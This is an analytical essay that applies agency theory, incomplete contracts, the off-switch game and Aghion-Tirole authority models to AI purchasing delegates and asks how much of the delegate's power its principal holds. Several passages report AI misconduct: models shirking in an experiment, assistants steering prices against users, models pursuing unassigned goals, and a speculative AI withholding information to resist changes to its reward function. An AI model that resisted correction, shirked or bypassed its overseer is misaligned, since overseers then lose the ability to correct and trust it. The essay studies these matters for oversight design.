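# Agency slack and information asymmetry in delegating to AI: how much of the agent's power the principal holds

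## Delegation, discretion and slack

Delegation means handing someone a task, along with some authority to decide how to do it. Economists and political scientists study it as a relationship between a principal, the person or organisation the work is for, and an agent, whoever does the work. The agent usually knows things that the principal does not, and may not do what the principal would have wanted. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) described the relationship as a contract. They wrote about shareholders and company managers, but they saw the same problem in universities, cooperatives, unions and government bureaus, and at every level of management inside a firm.

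The agent can now be an AI delegate, which is an AI system with permission to choose and carry out actions on someone's behalf. Purchasing departments were among the first to use them. Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. They point out that automation lets a firm bargain with suppliers it could not afford to negotiate with individually, and that both gains and systematic errors then multiply across transactions. A trade-press report, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), says that Maersk and Vodafone also use AI agents this way and that the contracts are binding.

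A manufacturer might use an AI delegate to place 1,000 supplier orders a month, at an average of $2,000 each. The delegate checks stock levels, collects quotes, negotiates prices and buys. It has processed far more quotes and delivery records than the purchasing manager will ever see, so it has better information about the market than she does, but she is still accountable for the orders. In this example, the vendor is the company that trained the AI, the deployer is the manufacturer that installed it, and the user is the manager who instructs it.

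*Delegation under anarchy*, a 2006 chapter by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues on how states control international organisations, defined delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can revoke. A principal must therefore be able both to give authority and to take it back. The US Congress becomes the president's principal when it authorises the president to design environmental regulations and keeps the power to withdraw that permission. Its power to remove a president by impeachment is not enough on its own. By this test the manufacturer is the principal, and the manager acts for it. The vendor shaped the delegate's behaviour but is not a principal, because it never gave the delegate a purchasing budget. A supplier whose catalogue sways the delegate also has influence over it without being its principal.

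### Discretion, autonomy and slack

Discretion is leeway that the principal grants on purpose, by setting a goal without setting the steps. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a commander who orders a lieutenant to take a hill grants more discretion than one who orders a frontal assault on the hill at noon. The manager grants wide discretion if she tells the delegate to keep both plants supplied at the lowest total cost, and very little if she tells it to buy 500 filters from the same supplier every Monday.

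Autonomy is the range of independent action open to the agent once all the principal's controls are in place, including whatever those controls fail to prevent. It is often used interchangeably with discretion, which the principal designs into the arrangement, but an agent can have much of one and little of the other. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had substantial discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for specific results. The manager could produce the same combination by leaving the goal open but requiring her signature on every order above $100. A delegate with a rigid list of instructions has little discretion, but it has a good deal of autonomy if nobody checks whether it follows them.

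Agency slack is independent action by the agent that the principal does not want. It differs from autonomy, which is the range of independent action available to the agent, because an agent may use all of its autonomy to the principal's benefit. Hawkins and colleagues divided slack into shirking, when the agent puts in too little effort, and slippage, when the agent shifts the outcome away from what the principal prefers and toward its own preferences. For example, a delegate shirks if it stops searching for suppliers after getting one quote, and slips if it consistently favours a certain kind of supplier against instructions.

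Both words come from the study of people and may not apply to software. Some experimental evidence on shirking comes from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), which used a game in which a model could either collect a small reward for itself or give up points to uncover a hidden hazard that threatened another model's decision. When checking for the hazard meant giving up 0.15 points, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol checked 98.9 per cent of the time. At 0.40 points, it checked 4.4 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already fallen to 5.6 per cent at 0.15 points. Yet in a second experiment, which scripted the partner's behaviour and varied how much credit the model received for the team's success, Fable 5 gave up points in 97.9 per cent of the cases where doing so left it with a lower score. The points were part of a score written into the prompt, so these results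 do not show that either model has a stable tendency to shirk. They do suggest that a buyer cannot tell how diligent a delegate will be just from knowing which model it is, since Fable 5 behaved so differently in the two experiments.

Slippage does not need a motive either. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) defines "adversarial delegation" in personal shopping assistants as a pattern in which the expected price of the recommended item is higher for wealthy users than for poor ones, even when the user has asked the assistant not to do this. The definition requires only a measurable relation between inputs and outputs and assumes no intentions. The manager could apply it to her own delegate by comparing the prices it accepts in months when the firm's budget is full with those it accepts when money is tight. For an AI delegate, then, "its own preferences" can simply mean the way its choices tend to depart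 from its instructions.

Incompetence fits neither category well. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between AI models and found that the weakest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of cases, against 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and none for the strongest. An agent that signs a losing contract by mistake has not saved itself effort or pursued its own goals, but the principal still bears the loss.

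### Hidden action and hidden information

Slack is hard to remove because the principal and the agent know different things. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that conflicting aims are neither sufficient nor necessary for slack. In the idealised economic model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that gets even a selfish agent to do what the principal wants. And an agent with exactly the principal's goals can still do something unwanted if the two have different information.

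In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) distinguished two kinds of ignorance on the principal's side. One is hidden action, also called moral hazard, which is conduct that the principal cannot observe. Suppose the manager has told the delegate to collect five quotes for every order. For order 212, a $2,000 batch of bearings, it collects one quote and accepts it. The manager sees the invoice and an on-time delivery, but she can't tell from the price how many quotes it collected, because bearing prices vary and $2,000 might be the best of five quotes in an expensive week or the only quote in a cheap one. Arrow stressed that the outcome must depend partly on something other than the agent's effort, because otherwise the principal could infer the effort from the result. His own example was a physician whose patient cannot check whether the care was as diligent as it could have been.

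Hidden information is what the agent knows and the principal doesn't. On order 645, the delegate buys hydraulic seals for $2,300 although another supplier offered the same seals for $2,000. It conceals nothing, and the manager can read both quotes. The delegate's records of late shipments suggest that the cheaper supplier would miss the delivery, and a stopped production line would cost far more than $300. But the delegate may have misread those records, so the manager can see exactly what it did and still not know whether it was the right choice.

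A complete log of quotes would expose order 212 but not order 645. To judge order 645, the manager would have to learn what the delegate knows about the market, and she delegated the work largely to avoid that.

Some hidden information concerns the agent itself, such as how able or reliable it is, and economists call the resulting problem adverse selection. *Agency Theory* (Zhang and Papagiannidis, 2025), a review of the field, lists interviews, reference checks, trial assignments and probation as employers' usual defences. A firm choosing an AI delegate can run trial orders, but it learns only how the AI behaves in the situations the firm thought to try.

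*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes some unusual sources of the information gap when the delegate is an AI. The AI works from a body of text that its manager has not seen. Its parameters, the numbers that training produced, can be inspected but are very hard to interpret. Its reasoning may be hidden, and it typically composes its explanation for a decision afterwards. The unseen text is a less serious problem for the manager than the parameters, because she could read the text if she had the time, while spending longer on the parameters would not help her.

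### What delegation costs

Jensen and Meckling define agency cost as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on assurances that it will behave (which they call bonding), and the residual loss. The residual loss is the money value of the difference that remains, given sensible spending on monitoring and bonding, between the agent's decisions and those that would have been best for the principal. Their definition of monitoring includes budget limits and operating rules as well as observation.

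Some invented figures show how the sum works for the manufacturer:

- **Monitoring.** The manager checks 100 of the 1,000 orders each month. A check takes half an hour and costs $30 of her time, which makes $3,000.
- **Bonding.** The delegate keeps a log and writes a justification for each order, at $1 an order, or $1,000. A human agent might bear this cost personally. Here the vendor bears it and presumably recovers it through its fee.
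- **Residual loss.** Assume that her checks catch every fault in the orders she looks at. Among the other 900, 90 cost $200 more than the order she would have placed had she known everything the delegate knew. That makes $18,000.

The agency cost is $22,000 a month, or 1.1 per cent of the $2 million that the delegate spends. The manager could remove the residual loss by checking every order, but the checks alone would cost $30,000, so she does better to accept 90 poor orders. The $22,000 is not a reason to do without the delegate either, because human buyers would cost $60,000 if they needed an hour for each order at $60 an hour. Hawkins and colleagues point out that delegation always carries some agency loss, even with a perfectly sincere agent, because contracting and supervision are never free. The principal has to weigh that loss against the benefits.

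How many orders should she check? Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a simple model. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of one review, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the rate at which errors spread. The expected cost per action is

*T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)*

If errors do not spread (β = 0), the manager should review every order when the expected harm (*h*) exceeds the cost of review (*c*), and none otherwise. If errors do spread and *h* is less than *c*, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (*c* − *h*)/2β*h*, provided this is no more than one. With a $30 review, $10 of expected harm and β of about 1.1, that share is roughly 0.9, as in the example above. If the harm rises to 0.8 of the review cost and β to 1.5, the share falls to 8 per cent.

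The spreading term matters a good deal for software. In the book's hypothetical case, a purchasing agent misled by one catalogue page places forty orders at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misreads a page makes one bad order. But the book admits that nobody has measured *h* or β in a real deployment. The formula also assumes that a review catches whatever is wrong, which order 645 gives reason to doubt. If the manager misses half the faults in the orders she checks, each $30 buys half as much.

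Darapaneni and colleagues also hold that an artificial agent has no interests of its own. They argue that residual loss arises anyway, because the principal cannot write down her whole objective, see everything the agent reads, or observe how it reaches its decisions. Rauba and colleagues dispute the claim about interests, citing tests in which AI models pursued goals that nobody had given them. The manufacturer's accounts would look much the same in either case, since residual loss measures how far the orders fell short, whatever the reason.

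### Whose power it is

Agency cost measures how much worse the orders turned out than they might have, so an agency cost of 1.1 per cent does not mean that the manager holds the other 98.9 per cent of the power. A delegate could buy very well every month even if the manager had no real ability to make it buy differently.

Power here means something like the capability to attain a wide variety of goals, which is the conception *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts from. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), uses a metric of human power that also accounts for what people know about the AI agent's actions, which bears directly on delegation. The manufacturer's delegate clearly exercises power in this sense, since it steers $2 million a month among competing suppliers and can keep the plants running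 or let them stop. The question is how much of the agent's power an observer should count as the principal's.

Suppose the manager decides tomorrow that she wants to favour local firms. She can change the instruction in a minute, but the delegate is better placed than she is to judge whether the orders then favour local firms as far as the market allows. Liang and Xu's negotiation experiment gives a hint of how control might divide between the deploying firm and the vendor. The level of patience written into the prompts, which a deploying firm can choose, accounted for 90 per cent of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how buyer and seller split the gains. The vendor also mattered. When models bargained against others from the same company, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. In this stylised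 game, the prompts spelled out the payoffs and both sides knew how patient the other was, so the 90 per cent figure probably overstates what an instruction would achieve in a real market.

Economists and political scientists have mostly studied this question with three measures. Hidden action is the part of the agent's conduct that the principal cannot see, such as skipping quotes for order 212. Monitoring cost is what the principal must spend to learn what the agent did and whether it was right. Residual control rights are rights to decide whatever the contract or instruction leaves open, such as whether the agent may sign a two-year supply deal that nobody mentioned.

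People who weigh these measures differently reach different answers. One view is that power stays with whoever keeps the right to decide, so the delegate's power belongs to the manufacturer as long as the manufacturer can overrule it or switch it off. Another is that power passes to whoever has the information. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the manager then keeps formal authority, the right to decide, while the delegate gains real authority, the effective control over decisions. A third view is that well-designed incentives keep even a better-informed agent acting in the principal's interest, though the agent still earns an agency rent, a gain beyond its costs that it receives because nobody can observe it perfectly. The last is that agency theory, which was developed around human managers and officials, does not fit highly capable AI and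 so cannot be used to determine how much of such a delegate's power its principal holds.

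## The view that power stays with whoever keeps the right to decide

Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, modeled the difference between employing someone and buying something from them. In a sales contract, the two sides agree now on what one will deliver and what the other will pay. In an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose the work later, within limits. Simon asked when rational people would prefer employment to a sale, and where they would set the limits on the employer's authority. Employment has an advantage when the employer cannot yet tell which task she will need and the worker doesn't much mind which one she picks, because she can then wait for better information before choosing.

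The manufacturer has something like an employment contract with its delegate. If it had wanted only 500 filters every Monday, it could have placed a standing order. It uses a delegate because it doesn't know what it will need next month, and the manager keeps the right to decide what those needs are. She can reject a purchase, or switch the delegate off and go back to human buyers, so on this view the delegate has power only as long as she allows it.

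In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), the economists Alchian and Demsetz argued that an employer has no more power to command a worker than a shopper has to command a grocer. Both can ask for what they want and go elsewhere if they don't get it. If this is correct, a manager's right to decide is only a right to stop dealing with someone, which every customer has. Anyone who thinks that power lies in the right to decide has to explain what else that right adds.

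### Who decides the missing things

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) distinguished the specific rights that a contract lists from the residual rights that it leaves out, and more or less defined ownership as holding the residual rights. Contracts are incomplete because it would be extremely costly to spell out what everyone must do and pay in every situation. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book, then finds that it could sell more. If the contract has no provision for another print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one.

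Residual rights matter because people plan around them. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), uses the example of a power plant that depends on the coal mine next door. A long-term contract can fix the coal's price and quantity, but it can't define purity because there are too many possible impurities. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it.

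This can stop a worthwhile investment. In an invented example, the plant's owner could spend $25 million on a boiler designed for the mine's low-ash coal and save $40 million on fuel, leaving the two firms together $15 million better off. But once she has installed the boiler, she can't recover the $25 million, and the mine's owner can threaten to dig high-ash coal, with which the boiler would save nothing. The two sides then bargain over the whole $40 million. If they split it evenly, the plant's owner gets $20 million, which is less than she spent. She foresees this and doesn't install the boiler. Economists call this the hold-up problem. If she already owns the mine, she can order low-ash coal and replace a mine manager who refuses to dig it, so she installs the boiler and keeps all $40 million of the savings.

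Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, sets out the general rule. When two parties split the gains from a deal evenly, an investor receives half of what the investment is worth if the deal goes ahead (*u*) and half of what it would be worth to her if the deal fell through (*v*):

*return = ½u + ½v*

For a plant owner who doesn't own the mine, *u* is 40 and *v* is 0, so the return is 20. If she owns the mine and can easily replace its manager, *v* is also 40 because she needs nobody's agreement, so the return is 40. The boiler is worth its cost of 25 whenever *v* is above 10.

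Ownership does not always raise *v* that far. Hart pointed out that buying the mine would be worth little if its manager were indispensable, since the manager could demand a huge salary increase for switching to low-ash coal. If the best available replacement could secure less than a quarter of the boiler's savings, the plant's owner would not invest even if she owned the mine. The right to dismiss an agent gives the principal less power the harder it is to manage without that agent. The manufacturer can manage without its delegate for now, because human buyers could still do the work. If those buyers leave the trade and take their knowledge of the market with them, the manufacturer's manager will have less power over the delegate, although the right to switch it off will be unchanged.

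In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) replied to Alchian and Demsetz that an owner can dismiss one worker and keep everything else, while a dissatisfied customer can only "fire" the whole firm, including its staff and machines. Hart and Moore reduced the owner's residual right to the single power to exclude people from the asset, and showed that this power can give the owner indirect control over people who need the asset to be productive.

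Their example is a yacht with a chef, a skipper and one customer, a tycoon. Learning a new cuisine would cost the chef 100 and be worth 240 to the tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split would give him only 80, so he doesn't learn it. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and drops out of the bargaining. The chef then expects half, or 120, and learns the cuisine. He does what the tycoon wants without a contract requiring it, because the tycoon controls access to the yacht.

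This reasoning may fit software better than people. Moore stresses that the theory concerns control over non-human assets, because people cannot transfer ownership of their skills. An AI delegate is an asset that somebody can own. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) observes that technology can also enforce limits on an AI agent's access to tools, communication channels and external systems. The manager could cut off the delegate's purchasing account in a minute. But other parties hold some of these rights. *Delegation Rights* (2026) examines platforms' control over AI agents working in a user's account, and *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that halting an agent mid-task would require support from the model's provider.

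A more serious difficulty is that Grossman and Hart assumed both sides had the same information. In the coal example, everyone can tell which kind of coal the mine is delivering. They also assumed that buying a firm does not in itself let the owner observe anything new, so she can audit only what an outside customer could have audited. If only the mine's manager could tell the two kinds of coal apart, the plant's owner could order low-ash coal and never know whether she was getting it. The theory makes a good case that residual rights give their holder power when both parties are equally informed, but it does not establish how much of that power remains when the agent knows more, as the delegate does with order 645, the expensive hydraulic seals. Moore adds that the model's predictions can change radically if the two sides bargain in a different way.

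### Decisions on loan

In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), Baker, Gibbons and Murphy concluded that a subordinate only borrows the right to decide, and that the boss can always take it back. A boss may announce that purchasing decisions now belong to her head buyer, but no court will stop her from overruling him. Grossman and Hart had similarly noticed that an owner cannot bind herself to intervene only when it would help, because residual rights cover exactly the matters nobody could specify in advance.

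Delegation within a firm therefore depends on a promise, which the boss keeps only as long as doing so benefits her. Suppose the head buyer proposes a deal that would cost her $10,000. If she breaks her promise and rejects it, he will stop looking for good deals, which are worth $3,000 a month to her. Ignoring interest, she does better to approve the bad deal if she expects to work with him for at least four more months.

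A human subordinate gains some independence because overruling him makes him search less hard afterward. An AI delegate will presumably search just as hard after the manager rejects an order, so she loses less by overruling it. This strengthens the case for counting the delegate's power as hers, although how often people use such a veto is a separate question.

But the manager can reverse a decision only until it commits the firm to someone else. If the manufacturer's delegate uses its authority to sign a two-year supply deal, she can forbid it to sign another, but the firm still owes the supplier two years of payments. Her right to overrule a decision like this helps only if she can use it before the delegate signs.

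### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the theory of incomplete contracts to AI. Many AI systems learn from a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation. A perfect reward function, like a contract that covered every eventuality, would give the right score even in situations its designers had never imagined. Real reward functions fall short for much the same reasons as real contracts. Designers cannot think of everything, and working out every detail takes too much work. They don't know how to teach a machine some of the things they care about, just as a contract cannot usefully depend on facts that no court could check. Sometimes they leave gaps on purpose and plan to revise the reward later, as firms plan to renegotiate.

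A robot that earns a reward for each box it moves across a room learns the job in an empty room. When it starts work, there is a vase in its path, and it ignores the vase because its reward function doesn't penalize breaking it. A human worker paid by the box would walk around it. Her contract has no written term about vases either, but law and social norms supply implied ones. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel guilty. She would also know that the vase doesn't matter if the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

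Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjectured that AI systems will need a similar ability to predict what a community would condemn, and to treat that as a reason not to act. They thought that writing the norms themselves into a machine would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. Their article predates today's AI delegates, which run on language models trained on vast amounts of human writing. Such a delegate would very probably avoid the vase. It is harder to say whether it would ask before buying from a cheap supplier that is suing the manufacturer, as a human buyer would know to do.

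The worker with the boxes also complicates the idea that power belongs to whoever decides what the contract leaves out. In the coal example, both sides notice the gap in the contract, and the mine's owner then fills it. The worker fills the gap herself, on the spot, using norms that neither she nor her employer chose. An AI delegate also has to settle most of what its instructions leave out as it works. The manager's residual right then becomes a right to object afterwards, which she can use only if she learns there was a gap.

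Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also considered AI systems that act strategically to resist changes to their goals, though they acknowledged this was more speculative. A system that expected its designers to rewrite its reward function might withhold information to keep the old one. In human contracts, a party who benefits from the existing terms can demand payment for agreeing to new ones, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested people might likewise have to "buy out" a strategic AI. The right to redirect such a system would depend partly on its cooperation.

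### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI system would cooperate with someone who wants to overrule it, using a simple model of a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot moves first. It can act immediately and bypass the human, tell her what it plans to do and wait for her decision, or switch itself off. Its goal is to do what is best for her, but it is unsure what that is. Acting immediately might mean disabling the switch or, for a purchasing delegate, just placing an order without asking.

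Suppose an order is worth +10 to the manufacturer with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The manager knows whether the order is good, but the delegate has only the probabilities. If the delegate places the order without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks and the manager never makes a mistake, she approves the order when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A delegate that acts in the manufacturer's interest will therefore ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

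People do make mistakes, though. Let *e* be the probability that the manager makes the wrong decision, whether the order is good or bad. Then

*value of asking = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e*

This equals 2 when *e* is 0.4. If the manager errs more than 40 per cent of the time, the manufacturer does better when the delegate doesn't ask. The threshold is 40 per cent because that is how often the delegate would be wrong if it placed the order on its own. When a good order gains as much as a bad one loses, and the delegate thinks the order is more likely to be good than bad, the manufacturer benefits from the delegate asking only if the manager errs less often than the delegate would. For example, a delegate that is right 95 per cent of the time should defer only to a manager who misjudges fewer than one order in twenty.

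As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues said that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. Their model of human error is more favourable to the overseer than a flat error rate, because it makes mistakes less likely when more is at stake. With one setting of that model, a manager who misjudges 45 per cent of the orders that would gain or lose 1 misjudges only 12 per cent of those that would gain or lose 10. She might sensibly leave small orders to the delegate and decide the large ones herself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might hold.

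Designers could get more deference by making the delegate less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies produces less value for the human. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, as a delegate comparing dozens of suppliers would. An overconfident robot, however, is difficult to correct.

A defender of the view can reply that the manager doesn't have to let the delegate choose whether to ask her. If the firm's bank releases no payment without her approval, the delegate has to ask, even when asking lowers the payoff. That keeps the decision with her, but it can also leave her worse off, because the payoffs in this game are hers too. If she errs half the time, an order is worth 1 with her veto and 2 without it.

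### When the agent has private information

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, changed this so that each side could know something the other didn't. They proved that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can make the decision alone with no loss to either, even if it doesn't know the whole truth. Neither the manager nor her delegate is in that position, because the delegate knows more about suppliers but the manager may know that one of the plants is about to close.

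In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files with the help of an AI assistant. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code produces these payoffs, and not running it produces 0:

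| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. She refuses if she has version 1.0, because running the code would lose 1 on average, and agrees if she has version 2.0, because running it would gain 2 on average. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that any code it asks about is modern, and refuses if she has version 1.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues showed that no other arrangement does as well. So in this example the assistant should run the code without asking her half the time, even though it shares her goals and knows that she is perfectly rational.

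Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In another version of the game, the operating system can be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the human sees only the first digit, the best arrangement is for the assistant to ask every time, which gives a payoff of 1. When she sees the full number, the best arrangement is for the assistant to ask about only one of the two types of code, which gives a payoff of 4/3. She is better off but makes fewer of the decisions. Garber and colleagues also considered a human who infers nothing from the fact that the assistant is asking. Giving this human more information can even lower the payoff.

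In these games the human gains when the assistant bypasses her and loses only the chance to decide, so the bypassing is not agency slack. The model assumes that the two sides share the same goals, play a single round and can ask and answer without reducing their payoff. That last assumption favours asking. A check costs the manufacturer $30, so its delegate would have more reason to skip the question than the assistant does. Garber and colleagues left open how often such bypassing arises in practice. They also cautioned that a payoff may not capture everything the human cares about, and a manager may well care about making the decision herself.

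Full communication would restore the human's position. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the two compatible combinations. The expected payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant could ask every time without loss. Garber and colleagues proved that an AI can always ask without loss when it can pass on everything it has observed. Partial communication is less dependable, and they constructed games in which allowing the AI one extra message makes it switch from always asking to almost never asking. For order 645, full communication would have to include all the delivery records behind the delegate's choice.

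## The view that power passes to whoever has the information

The manager cannot read all the delivery records behind order 645, which is for expensive hydraulic seals, but she can still refuse the order. She has little reason to, because without the records she has no better order to replace it with. On this view, the power to choose the supplier has passed to the delegate, even though the manager still has the right to decide.

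Aghion and Tirole recount the sociologist Max Weber's observation that government officials may have substantial control over the bureaucracy even though they do not own the means of administration. Similarly, in companies, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole explained this pattern by what each side knows. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she won't if the subordinate is much better informed and their aims are not too far apart.

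### Why an uninformed principal approves

In their model, a principal can choose one of several projects or do nothing. The projects look identical until someone investigates. Each would bring the principal a profit and the agent a private benefit, such as a perk, a better career or less work. The principal's favourite project would bring her a profit of *B*, and the agent's favourite would bring her α*B* on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures congruence, or how far the agent's preferred choice also serves the principal. Doing nothing brings 0, and some projects are so bad that nobody would pick one blindly.

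The principal and the agent both investigate. The principal learns all the payoffs with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*, and each can raise its chances by working harder. The agent then makes a recommendation and the principal decides.

- With probability *E*, the principal knows the payoffs. She picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends, and gets *B*.
- With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, only the agent knows them. It recommends its own favourite, she approves, and she gets α*B* on average.
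- Otherwise neither knows, and she does nothing.

Adding these up and subtracting her cost of learning, *g*(*E*), gives

*principal's payoff = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)*

The manager can do best by approving the agent's recommendation even when she knows it is recommending what it prefers. Suppose five firms bid to service the manufacturer's machines. One contract is worth 100 to the manufacturer, one is worth nothing, and each of the other three would lose 200. If the manager picks blindly, she can expect to lose 100. If she refuses them all, she gets 0. If the agent's favourite is the best contract 80 per cent of the time and the worthless one otherwise, approving it is worth 80 on average. Even if the favourite were the best contract only 30 per cent of the time, approval would be worth 30, which is still better than refusing.

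Now let *E* be 0.1, *e* be 0.9 and *B* be 100. The principal decides 10 cases in 100 herself. In 81 cases (0.9 × 0.9) only the agent knows the payoffs, so it has real authority. In the other 9, nothing happens. If α is 0.8, her payoff before the cost of learning is 10 + 0.81 × 80 = 74.8. If α is 0.3, it is 10 + 0.81 × 30 = 34.3. The agent decides 81 cases either way. Congruence affects how satisfied she is with the decisions, but here it doesn't affect how many she makes. Whether satisfaction without control is a kind of power is a separate question.

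### When both sides adjust

These figures hold effort fixed, but in the full model each side's effort depends on the other's. A principal who learns the payoffs gets *B* instead of the *e*α*B* she can expect from relying on the agent, so

*value of learning = (1 − αe)B*

With the numbers above, learning is worth 28 to the principal when α is 0.8 and 73 when it is 0.3, so a principal who trusts the agent less will investigate more. The agent benefits from its own research only when she knows nothing, so it does less research when she investigates more.

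Some invented costs show where this leads. Suppose that learning the payoffs with probability *E* costs the principal 140*E*², which makes 0.1 her best choice when α is 0.8 and *e* is 0.9. Suppose also that the agent's best choice of *e* is always 1 − *E*. In 100 cases:

| | Principal decides | Agent decides | Nothing happens | Principal's average payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **α = 0.8** | 10 | 81 | 9 | 73.4 |
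| **α = 0.3, neither side adjusts** | 10 | 81 | 9 | 32.9 |
| **α = 0.3, only the principal adjusts** | 26 | 67 | 7 | 36.5 |
| **α = 0.3, both adjust** | 28 | 52 | 20 | 32.6 |

When the principal distrusts the agent, she makes nearly three times as many decisions. But once the agent cuts back its research, there are 20 cases in which nobody learns anything, and she ends up slightly worse off than if neither side had adjusted. The central trade-off in the model is between the principal's control and the agent's initiative.

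It does not apply to ordinary misconduct. Aghion and Tirole note that when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, closer checks make the agent behave better. Checking whether the delegate collected five quotes for order 212 is a check of this kind. Order 645 is closer to their model, since nobody could have said beforehand which seals to buy.

If an AI delegate keeps searching just as hard after the manager overrules it, its case is closer to the third row of the table than to the fourth. But it may not keep searching as hard, since models in Malenfant's game checked less when checking cost them more.

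The principal could also hand over formal authority, so that she can no longer overrule the agent. With the same costs, the agent would then always learn the payoffs and she would stop investigating. When α is 0.8, she would get 80, compared with 73.4 if she kept authority. When α is 0.3, she would get 30, compared with 32.6. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect firms to give up the right to decide where initiative matters, where they can trust the agent, or where little is at stake for them. They list purchasing among the decisions that companies very often leave to their divisions. But if an AI agent searches equally hard either way, the principal gains nothing by giving up her right to overrule it.

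### What gives an agent more real authority

An agent's real authority grows when the principal finds it harder to learn the payoffs, and the most familiar reason is that she has too much to supervise. At half an hour each, checking all 1,000 orders would take the manufacturer's manager 500 hours a month, about three times a full-time job, so most orders go through on the delegate's judgment. Aghion and Tirole argued that overload can benefit human organisations because an overloaded boss has to leave her subordinates alone, which encourages them to look for good projects. A firm can therefore gain by giving her more people than she can comfortably supervise, whereas nobody would believe a mere promise not to interfere. An AI delegate that works equally hard under close supervision doesn't need this encouragement, so overload only reduces the firm's control.

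Urgency has a similar effect. If the principal can start investigating only when a proposal arrives, and loses profit while she waits, she will investigate less when the opportunity is short-lived, and not at all when congruence is high enough. If a supplier's quote lapses in ten minutes, for example, the manager has no time for a half-hour check. Aghion and Tirole suggested that an agent might deliberately submit a project late if the principal would dislike it, although she could learn to treat lateness as a warning.

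They also mention lenient rules. If the manufacturer lets the delegate place any order under $5,000 without a signature, the delegate will decide most orders, since the average is $2,000. A boss can achieve much the same informally by becoming known for intervening only in important matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this restraint from rubber-stamping. A boss who can see that a small order is wrong and lets it pass has chosen to give up that decision, while a boss who can't tell whether it is wrong has little choice. The two would be hard to distinguish by their approval records.

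Some principals let the agent act first and review its decisions later. They then overrule a decision only when the mistake costs more than reversing it would. If cancelling an order cost the manufacturer $300, the 90 orders a month that each cost $200 too much would all stand, even if the manager found every one.

An agent with many superiors may also gain real authority. Two owners who each receive half the profit have less reason to investigate than a single owner, and each may leave the work to the other. Aghion and Tirole found that this usually weakens oversight unless investigating gets harder very quickly as a person does more of it. In that case, several people who each check a little can learn more than one person who checks a lot. When superiors want different things, the agent can sometimes play them against each other, although it may also face more vetoes. If one of the manufacturer's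 plants wants low stocks and the other wants fast delivery, a delegate that serves both has to decide how to balance them unless somebody tells it.

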